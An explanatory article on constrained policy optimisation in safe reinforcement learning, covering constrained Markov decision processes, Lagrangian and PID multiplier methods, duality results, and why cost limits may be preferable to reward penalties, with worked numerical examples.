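# Constrained policy optimisation for safe reinforcement learning

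## What does it mean to train an agent under a cost limit?

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. An ordinary reinforcement learning program maximises one number, the reward. CPO adds a second number, the cost, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit set by the designer. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested CPO on simulated robots in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their motivating example is an industrial arm that learns to assemble a new product. If the arm can try anything while it learns, it can break itself, damage the plant or hurt people working nearby.

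Work on such problems is called safe reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among its promising applications, and reviews seven common ways to express a safety requirement mathematically. CPO uses one of these, a limit on expected total cost, which determines much of what the method can and cannot do.

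### Rewards, policies and values

At each step, the agent takes an action in the environment's current state, and the environment moves to a new state, often partly by chance. For a walking robot, the state could be the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action could be the forces at its motors. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is now usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights, $\theta$. A trajectory, $\tau$, is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

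The mathematical model of this setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of the states, actions, reward function, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and probabilities of starting in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which Murphy (2024) presents in *Reinforcement Learning* as a simplification of the general case.

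After each step the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a number that rates the step. The return adds up the rewards of a whole trajectory and usually gives later ones less weight:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. OpenAI's tutorial chapter *Part 1* gives two reasons for discounting, that cash now is better than cash later and that an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not have a finite value. The Stanford notes *RL Basics* use $1/(1-\gamma)$ as a rough horizon, so an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ looks about 100 steps ahead. For that agent, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted sum of 100.

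Because of chance, the same policy produces different returns in different runs. The quantity to maximise is therefore the average over runs, the expected return $J_R(\pi)$. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards when the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

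$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

For example, an agent might make a single decision before the run ends: go fast, which earns 10, or go slow, which earns 4. If the policy goes fast half the time, the value of the only state is 7. Going fast has an advantage of 3 and going slow an advantage of −3.

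### How a policy improves

The agent has no formula for $J_R$. It has only the runs it has made. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected return fastest, and the agent can estimate it from those runs. OpenAI's *Part 3*, from the same tutorial, derives it for runs of finite length without discounting:

$$\nabla_\theta J_R(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

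The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely. The advantage scales this change, so actions that turned out better than average become more likely and worse ones become less likely. The formula is useful because it has no term for the environment. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish from the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by averaging over recorded runs, without knowing how the environment works.

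We can check this by hand in the fast-or-slow problem. Let $p$ be the probability of going fast, and treat $p$ as the weight to adjust. At $p=0.5$, the fast action contributes $0.5\times\frac{1}{0.5}\times 3=3$, and the slow action contributes $0.5\times\left(-\frac{1}{0.5}\right)\times(-3)=3$. The total is 6, which is the slope of the expected return $10p+4(1-p)=4+6p$.

This estimate holds only near the policy that produced the data. If the weights move far, the new policy visits other states and takes other actions, and the old runs reveal little about it. OpenAI's tutorial warns that pushing further on the same batch of data can make performance collapse. An algorithm that reuses data from the old policy thus needs a measure of how far the new one has moved, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In a state $s$, for a new policy $\pi'$ and an old policy $\pi$, it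 is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the old policy goes fast 50% of the time. A new policy that goes fast 60% of the time has a divergence of $0.6\ln 1.2+0.4\ln 0.8\approx 0.020$. At 70% the divergence is 0.082, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the divergence. The divergence also depends on the starting point. Moving from 1% to 21% is the same 20-point change as moving from 50% to 70%, but the divergence is 0.46 because an action that the old policy almost never took has become common. The measure is also asymmetric, so moving from 70% to 50% gives 0.087 instead of 0.082. CPO averages the divergence over the states that the old policy visits and keeps the average below a small number $\delta$. The policies that meet this limit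 form the trust region.

### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. A cost function works exactly like a reward function: it assigns a number to every step. Each cost has its own expected discounted total, $J_{C_i}(\pi)$. A policy is feasible if it keeps every one of these totals within its limit, and the feasible set $\Pi_C$ contains all such policies:

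$$\Pi_C=\{\pi : J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

With a single cost, the problem is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises the return $J_R(\pi)$ subject to the cost limit $J_C(\pi)\le d$. The designer sets $d$ separately from the reward, instead of subtracting a weighted penalty for cost from the reward.

Since cost has the same mathematical form as reward, it also has a value function, an advantage and a policy gradient, so methods built for reward can be used for cost. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the formulation's popularity. However, the discount factor also applies to harm, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a collision at step 300 counts for about 5% of a collision at the start. A limit of 10 is then equivalent to a steady cost of 0.1 per step, which is different from "at most ten collisions per run". Ray, Achiam and Amodei also allow undiscounted totals and long-run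 averages in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which avoid this distortion.

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), the standard reference for the theory, grew out of the control of systems with several competing aims. Its publisher, Routledge, mentions a controller that must keep delays and losses low and throughput high, and one chapter treats a single-server queue.

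### Why the best policy may be random

Now let the fast action in the earlier problem cost 1 and the slow action cost nothing, and let the limit be 0.3. A policy that goes fast with probability $p$ has

$$J_R=4+6p,\qquad J_C=p.$$

Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy goes fast as often as the limit allows, which is 30% of the time, and earns 5.8 on average. Always going fast would earn 10 but breaks the limit. The only deterministic policy the limit permits is always going slow, which earns 4, less than the mixture.

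The limit applies only to the average cost over runs, so a policy can meet a limit of 0.3 even if three in ten runs have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. If a cost of 1 represents a collision, the agent can collide in 30% of its runs and still comply.

The need for chance is general, and the exact method for small problems explains why. When states and actions are few and the transition probabilities are known, the solver can replace the policy, as the unknown, by the discounted share of time $x(s,a)$ that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) set out the construction. Both totals become weighted sums of these shares:

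$$J_R=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_C=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

The shares cannot be negative, and they have to balance. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$,

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The time spent in a state has to match the runs that start there plus the flow from other states. Every condition is linear, so this is a linear program, and good general solvers exist for those. Dividing each $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state recovers the policy's probabilities.

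Without the cost limit, the balance conditions define a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to the deterministic policies. A linear program always has a solution at a corner, so an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic. The cost limit cuts through the shape and creates new corners, which can lie partway along an edge between two deterministic policies. In the fast-or-slow problem, the shape is a line from "always slow" to "always fast", and the limit cuts it at 30%.

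An agent needs little randomness to act optimally under cost limits. A decade before Altman's book, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proved that with $K$ limits on long-run averages, an agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for $M$ limits on discounted totals, where some best policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would.

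Even so, people may object to any randomness at all. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a website where a die decides what each customer sees. Recorded pseudorandom numbers would make the decisions reproducible but no easier to justify to the customer, and the same goes for a self-driving car. However, requiring a deterministic policy may lose a lot of reward (4 instead of 5.8 here), and the post proves that even finding out whether any such policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The 1989 paper shows that a fixed rotation, which needs no randomness, is also optimal when there is only one limit and it applies to a long-run average. Here, that would mean going fast in three out of every ten decisions. The question seldom comes up in deep reinforcement learning because the networks normally output probabilities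 anyway.

An average limit also makes the behaviour allowed in one run depend on the costs of unrelated runs. Suppose half of all runs start in a second state, where the agent has no choice and incurs no cost. In the other half it can now go fast 60% of the time, since the zero-cost runs bring the average back to 0.3. An ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state. With a cost limit, the best policy depends on how often runs start in each state, as the blog post shows in a different two-state example. This leads to an inconsistency. An agent that finds itself in the state with a choice, and applies the limit of 0.3 afresh from there, would go fast only 30% of the time, so the plan that was best at the outset no longer looks permissible. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports a similar conflict for limits on expected frequencies, where the only optimal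 policy can violate Bellman's principle that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Limits on each individual run do not cause this conflict.

### From linear programs to policy search

A linear program needs a variable for every pair of state and action. One of the simulated robots in Achiam and colleagues' experiments, a four-legged "ant", has a state of 32 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into only ten intervals would give $10^{32}$ states. The linear program also needs the transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

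Policy search looks for an approximate solution among the policies that a network of fixed shape can represent. It starts from one of these policies and improves the network's weights in small steps using sampled runs. The policy gradient gives one direction for reward and another for cost. Policy search isn't guaranteed to find the best feasible policy. It also produces hundreds or thousands of policies before the final one, and the agent acts on every one of them to collect data. This issue doesn't arise with a linear program, which produces only one policy.

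### At the end, at every update, or in every run

So "the agent stays within its limit" can mean at least three things. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after update $k$, $\pi_{\text{final}}$ the policy at the end of training, and $C(\tau)$ the cost return of a single run.

| Demand | Condition | Consequence in the fast-or-slow problem |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of training | $J_C(\pi_{\text{final}})\le d$ | Any behaviour during training; afterwards fast at most 30% of the time |
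| At every update | $J_C(\pi_k)\le d$ for all $k$ | Fast at most 30% of the time from the first policy to the last |
| In every single run | $C(\tau)\le d$ with probability 1 | Never fast |

The solution to a standard CMDP is a policy whose average cost is within the limit, but the CMDP places no condition on the policies that the agent tries during training. That is enough in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody, but not for the factory arm. Ray and colleagues recommend the CMDP as the common formalism for safe exploration, but acknowledge that it does not by itself provide a way to stay within the limit during training, or even to measure whether an agent has done so. They propose reporting the cost of the final policy separately from the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training. The cost rate is informative, but limiting it is a weaker requirement than applying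 the limit at every update. For example, if ninety updates have a cost of 0.2 and ten have a cost of 0.9, the average is 0.27, which is within a limit of 0.3 even though ten updates exceed it.

CPO aims to keep the policy within the cost limit at every update. Achiam and colleagues contrast it with methods that learn a weight on cost during training, which guarantee a feasible policy only once they have converged. They claim "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which is only "near" because each update relies on approximations. The claim also applies to the average cost, $J_C$.

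For many purposes, people would want the limit to hold in every run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates limits on total cost with an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. The driver needs the car to stay within that limit on every trip. Suppose the car needs 80% of the battery on half of its trips and 110% on the other half. The average is 95%, so the car satisfies a limit on expected energy use, but it runs out of energy on half of its trips.

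A limit on the average cost also limits the probability that a single run is unsafe. If each visit to an unsafe state costs 1 and costs are not discounted, the probability that a run contains an unsafe visit cannot exceed the expected cost, so a limit of 0.01 keeps that probability to at most 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function that has this effect and works out how much tighter the limit must be when costs are discounted. However, a policy can keep the probability to 1% and still exceed the cost limit. An agent that enters an unsafe state in 1% of its runs and stays there for 50 steps has an expected cost of 0.5, fifty times the limit. Enforcing a probability limit through an average may therefore rule out good policies. If costs cannot be negative, only a limit of zero on the average guarantees that every run stays within the limit.

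The strictest requirement is that the limit hold in every run and after every update. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems in which the limit must hold with probability 1 even during training, with planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. An agent cannot meet this requirement by trial and error alone. In the fast-or-slow problem, it would have to learn that going fast costs 1 without ever going fast, so it needs some knowledge of the danger before it starts.

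## Why set a cost limit instead of a penalty in the reward?

To make an agent avoid harm, designers often penalise cost in the reward instead of limiting it. They pick a weight $w$, subtract $w$ times the cost from the reward at every step, and run any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for walking forward, plus a bonus for not falling, minus penalties for energy use and for hard impacts of the feet. The designer has to choose a weight for each term.

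### Fixed penalties

In the fast-or-slow problem, the limit of 0.3 lets the agent go fast at most 30% of the time. If the agent goes fast with probability $p$ and pays a penalty of $w$ per unit of cost, its expected penalised return is

$$4+6p-wp=4+(6-w)\,p.$$

No fixed weight makes the policy that the designer wants the agent's only best choice. The agent does best by always going fast if the weight is below 6, and by always going slow if it is above 6. At exactly 6, every value of $p$ gives the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer 30% to 0% or 100%.

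Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a small monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two lookout points. It earns reward for time at the base, but must spend at least a third of its time at each lookout point. From the base it must go to one of the lookout points, and from a lookout point it can stay or return. The best policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time at each location. If the penalty weights for both lookout points are below 1, an agent that maximises the penalised reward returns to base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at the corresponding lookout point forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same penalised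 reward.

Weights are also hard to choose when the aim is only a reasonable compromise. Achiam and colleagues tested this on Ant-Circle, where their simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost for being outside a safe region narrower than the circle. They trained it with trust region policy optimisation, a standard method without cost limits, and penalised the cost with a weight of 1, 5 or 50. At a weight of 1, the agents maximised reward but incurred very high costs. At 5, they minimised cost but never learned to earn any reward. A weight between 1 and 5 may work well, but to find it the designer must train again for each guess.

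A large penalty can stop learning altogether. Tessler and colleagues suggest this happens because the agent earns little reward early in training, so the penalty dominates. Before learning what earns reward, the agent may settle on a policy that does almost nothing. A penalty weight that suits the finished policy can therefore be too large at the start of training.

They also tried the same weights on six simulated robots. The cost was the average motor torque, with a limit of 25%. The last column shows results for their own method, which learns the weight during training. Each cell gives torque, then reward.

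| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
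| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 is severe enough to leave the half-cheetah with no reward, but too weak to bring the swimmer or the humanoid under the limit. A larger weight does not reliably reduce torque, since the humanoid used more at 100 than at 0.1. The learned weight came much closer to the limit overall, although it ended slightly above it on three of the six robots. It did badly on the walker, which was already within the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward without one.

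### The Lagrangian

Learning the weight during training is an old idea from constrained optimisation. The penalised objective, with the limit included, is called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is now a variable, the multiplier. To see how this encodes the limit, fix a policy and look for the multiplier that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and a growing $\lambda$ pushes $L$ down without end. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest value is $J_R(\pi)$, at $\lambda=0$. Maximising over policies afterwards therefore gives the original problem:

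$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\,L(\pi,\lambda)\;=\;\max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d}J_R(\pi).$$

This form is no easier to solve, but reversing the order of the two optimisations gives an easier problem. For a fixed $\lambda$, maximising $L$ over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$, because the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy. The maximum, $D(\lambda)$, is never below the best feasible return, because a feasible policy has $L(\pi,\lambda)\ge J_R(\pi)$ for every multiplier. The dual problem is to find the multiplier with the lowest $D(\lambda)$. It has only one unknown per cost limit, and $D$ is convex (bowl-shaped), so moving downhill leads to the minimum.

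In the fast-or-slow problem,

$$L=4+0.3\lambda+(6-\lambda)\,p.$$

For $\lambda$ below 6 the maximum is at $p=1$, which gives $D=10-0.7\lambda$. For $\lambda$ above 6 it is at $p=0$, which gives $D=4+0.3\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda=6$, where $D=5.8$, which is exactly what the best feasible policy earns. This value of the multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable reward rises with the limit. Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.31 would let the agent earn 0.06 more, which is 6 per unit of cost.

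### Why there is no duality gap

In many optimisation problems the minimum of $D$ is higher than the true optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap. Returns are not a concave function of the action probabilities, so one would expect a gap here. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it turns right at two junctions in a row. A policy that always turns right earns 1 and a policy that never does earns 0, so their average return is 0.5. A policy that averages their action probabilities turns right half the time at each junction, and its expected return is only 0.25.

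*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is nevertheless zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The proof describes policies by the discounted shares of time used in the previous section's linear program, instead of by action probabilities. Averaging the shares of two policies always gives the shares of some policy. In the example, that policy turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second, which it reaches only after a right turn, so it earns 0.5. Averaging the shares of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy whose cost and reward both lie between theirs in the same proportion. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition implies that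 the gap is zero.

The theorem covers all possible policies, whereas a neural network of fixed size can represent only some. Let $\epsilon$ bound how far the network's action probabilities have to be from those of the policy it imitates, summed over actions in the worst state. For one cost limit, Paternain and colleagues show that the optimum of the network's dual problem falls short of the true optimum by at most

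$$(B_0+\lambda_\epsilon B)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ bound the reward and cost per step and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. With both bounds equal to 1, a multiplier of 6, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss could be 7 out of a maximum return of 100. They describe this as almost no price, which holds only if $\epsilon$ is really small. As they acknowledge, networks for continuous actions usually output just the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. A bell curve has one peak and cannot represent "30% fast, 70% slow" as two separate speeds.

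They demonstrate this on a grid where the shortest path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly for each multiplier, the gap nearly vanished. With a single policy gradient step per multiplier, it shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. The gap grew as the policy grouped states more coarsely. The result also depends on fixed dynamics, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which uncertainty about the dynamics creates a gap.

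### Why the right multiplier is not enough

Finding the best multiplier and then solving an ordinary problem is not enough, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain. Every optimal policy of the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may do so too. At $\lambda=6$ in the fast-or-slow problem, all policies do, including the one that always goes fast and exceeds the limit by 0.7. Zero duality gap means that the dual problem gives the right value, 5.8, but it does not determine which policy to use.

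Such ties arise whenever only a random policy is optimal for the constrained problem, because the unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda c$ always has a deterministic optimal policy too.

Suppose that an agent finds the exact best policy for each multiplier, and that the multiplier changes by 0.1 times the excess cost after each round. When the multiplier is below 6, the agent always goes fast and exceeds the cost limit by 0.7, so the multiplier rises by 0.07. When it is above 6, the agent always goes slow, and the multiplier falls by 0.03. In the long run, the agent goes fast in three rounds out of ten. This gives an average cost of 0.3 and an average reward of 5.8, the best possible within the limit. But whichever round the designer stops after, the policy from that round is either unsafe or more cautious than necessary.

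### What happens during training

In deep reinforcement learning, finding the best policy for each multiplier would take far too long. A Lagrangian method changes the policy and the multiplier together, a little at a time. One round looks like this:

1. Run the current policy $\pi_k$ and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the expected cost $J_C(\pi_k)$, and the advantages of the chosen actions for reward and for cost.
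3. Update the multiplier by $\lambda_{k+1}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\bigr)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
4. Change the policy's weights slightly in the direction that raises $J_R-\lambda_{k+1}J_C$, using the reward advantage minus $\lambda_{k+1}$ times the cost advantage.

When the cost is too high, the penalty grows until the policy brings the cost within the limit. This growth is poorly timed because the penalty's multiplier is a running total of past violations. The multiplier keeps growing while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling.

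We can see this in the fast-or-slow problem with $p$ as the only weight, a policy step size of 0.01 and $\alpha=1$. Training starts at $p=0.3$, exactly on the limit, with a multiplier of 4. Because this is below 6, the extra reward for going fast still exceeds the penalty, and $p$ rises. After about 16 rounds the multiplier reaches 6 and $p$ peaks at 0.5. $p$ then falls but stays above 0.3 for about another 15 rounds, while the multiplier climbs to 8. $p$ keeps falling and reaches 0.1 before the multiplier is back down to 6. The cycle takes about 63 rounds and repeats without dying out, with the cost over the limit half the time.

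Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this oscillation is typical of badly tuned controllers that act only on accumulated error. The multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. They build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the policy's parameters move like a mass on a spring and the curvature of the reward and cost functions provides the friction. The fast-or-slow problem has no friction because both functions are straight lines in $p$. Real problems usually have some curvature, but Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments they tried.

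The lag is visible in larger problems too. In the monitoring task, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that the multiplier crossed its threshold after about 382,000 updates, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. Achiam and colleagues saw a different failure on Ant-Circle, where an agent with a learned multiplier roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run at about iteration 350. Running made violations much more rewarding, so holding the cost down suddenly required a higher multiplier, and the learned one took time to catch up. Starting with a high multiplier does not solve the problem. A starting value of 1,000, which they tried on a simpler robot, kept the cost under the limit but substantially reduced the reward. CPO has no such lag because it computes the multiplier from scratch at every update.

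### Reward constrained policy optimisation

Tessler and colleagues dealt with timing by updating the multiplier slowly. In their method, reward constrained policy optimisation, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. The critic is a network that estimates the value of states under the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's shrinks to zero over training, so the penalty is practically constant on the timescale of the policy's updates.

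The method can also limit quantities that are not discounted sums, such as average torque or the probability of a crash. A critic cannot learn these in the usual way, from one step to the next, so the policy trains on a discounted penalty as a guide, while the multiplier is adjusted according to the cost the designer wants to limit. In a small grid world, a Mars rover had to reach a goal past rocks with a crash probability of at most 1% in one test and 50% in another. In both tests, the method learned faster and more steadily than a Lagrangian method without the guide.

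Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges to a feasible policy, on the main condition that every local minimum of the guiding penalty satisfies the real limit. This is plausible for a limit on torque, because a robot that applies no torque is feasible. In harder problems, an agent may get stuck at a policy whose cost is still too high but which no small change can lower, and then the guarantee does not apply. The theorem also does not guarantee that the final policy performs well or that earlier policies satisfy the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that if the multiplier adjusts slowly, the policy can exceed the limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

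### Controlling the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues went the other way and made the multiplier respond faster. They borrowed proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, one of the most widely used techniques in control engineering. Let $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ be the current excess cost. Their multiplier is

$$\lambda_k=\max\Bigl(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\max\bigl(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\bigr)\Bigr),$$

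where $I_k$ is the running total of the excess, never allowed below zero. With $K_P=K_D=0$ this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

The proportional term, with strength $K_P$, responds to the current excess. It becomes zero as soon as the cost returns to the limit, while the running total still has to come back down. In the spring picture, it adds friction. With $K_P=10$ in the fast-or-slow example, $p$ peaks at about 0.41 instead of 0.5, and the next dip only reaches 0.28. The derivative term, with strength $K_D$, responds when the cost rises, even if it is still under the limit, and does nothing when the cost falls. The running total is still needed because the other two terms are zero at the solution, where the multiplier has to be 6.

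They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks built by Ray and colleagues in which robots have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. With a four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, raising $K_I$ made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but it also reduced the reward. This was because the penalty's share of the objective swung between almost none and almost all from one update to the next, so the agent had little chance to learn the task. Adding a proportional term of 0.25 or 1 damped most oscillations for any $K_I$ above 0.0001, and reward stayed relatively high up to a $K_I$ of about 0.1. The proportional term also reduced the total violation over training across a wide range of settings in all four environments for which they report it. In another task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

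The controller still has to match the scale of the reward. If every reward in the fast-or-slow problem were ten times larger, the right multiplier would be 60, and a controller tuned for 6 would be slow to reach it. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training then looked nearly the same when they multiplied or divided all rewards by ten.

Later tests are less favourable to PID control. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. The PID method earned at least as much reward as a plain Lagrangian method on the five walking, running and swimming tasks. It did far worse on navigation, earning 6.4 against 21.8 when a simple robot had to reach goals, and 6.2 against 27.7 with a car, although the plain method slightly exceeded the limit in the second case. The settings may explain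 these results, since Stooke and colleagues tuned theirs by hand, but if so, the method is less robust than the original experiments suggested.

Belouadah and colleagues propose their own correction, a proportional term that is added to the multiplier only when the cost is over the limit and that sets its own strength. The term is proportional to the excess and inversely proportional to the squared length of the cost gradient. This keeps the correction small where cost changes steeply with the policy's weights, so that it doesn't overshoot, and makes it strong where cost is nearly flat. The method's average final cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, and it had the highest reward of the methods within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On the half-cheetah, however, several methods earned more reward without exceeding the limit. The method also needs a decent estimate of the cost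 gradient, which is hard to get when costs are rare, and its strength differed between the walking and navigation tasks (0.85 and 0.3).

### Getting one good policy at the end

Damping makes training smoother but does not by itself guarantee that the final policy is good. According to the overview in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), early Lagrangian methods had guarantees only in the limit of infinite training, and a well-known method from 2020 has guarantees for the average over all policies seen in training. Guarantees for the final policy are more recent.

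An average over policies is awkward to use because the designer has to store every policy and pick one at random for deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the cost limit then holds only on average over the random choice, and that the chosen policy may violate it badly.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment. Whenever the agent falls behind on a requirement, the multiplier rises and the agent switches behaviour. They prove that the long-run averages in a single run then meet every limit with probability 1. In a test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met all four requirements. The method suits a patrol robot that works for a long time, but not tasks in which a short spell of unsafe behaviour is unacceptable, because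 the agent still alternates between policies that individually break the limits.

Lu and colleagues remove the tie between policies instead. They add a small bonus for randomness, $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, so that each multiplier has exactly one best policy. In the fast-or-slow problem this policy goes fast with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=1$, a multiplier of 6.85 gives $p=30\%$, and the agent can stay there. But the bonus generally pulls the policy away from the true optimum, so $\tau$ has to be small for an accurate answer. A smaller $\tau$ also makes the policy react more sharply to the multiplier. At $\tau=0.1$, lowering the multiplier from 6.085 to 6 moves $p$ from 30% to 50%.

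In their own test, on a problem with one decision and two actions, an earlier Lagrangian method kept oscillating while theirs converged to the best policy and to zero violation. They also prove that the number of policy gradient evaluations their method needs to come within an error $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the limit grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many evaluations. That is slow, but in the comparable earlier result for several cost limits, the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many. Unlike most earlier proofs, theirs does not require that runs can start in every state. It covers policies stored as tables and a simple class of parametrised policies, but not deep networks.

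### Who writes the cost function?

Ray and colleagues argue that a limit is a better way to state a safety requirement than a weight, and all of this machinery is worthwhile only if they are right. Engineers normally make systems safe by keeping them away from hazards, and a constraint expresses this directly. With a weight, nobody can work out before training which value corresponds to the required level of safety. A fixed weight also does not address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe.

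A penalty also gives the agent an incentive to reduce cost even when it is already acceptable. If a cost of 0.3 is acceptable, a penalty weight of 7 still drives the agent to zero cost, and it gives up 1.8 in reward for safety the designer did not require. With a limit, the agent gains nothing by reducing cost below the level the designer has set.

Ray and colleagues discuss the serious objection that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". Alignment here means getting an agent to do what its user intends. Much of the difficulty is that a reward function can look right and still reward the wrong behaviour. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost function, which people can also get wrong. Many safety researchers would rather try to learn what people want from human judgements than write safety rules by hand, because handwritten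 rules tend to leave out some dangers.

Ray and colleagues reply that the two approaches are compatible, because the techniques that learn a reward function from human data can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that separating the two makes learning easier, since "do" and "don't" are different kinds of instruction and an algorithm that exploits the difference has less to search through. They also expect prohibitions to carry over between tasks. A reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a human applies to both.

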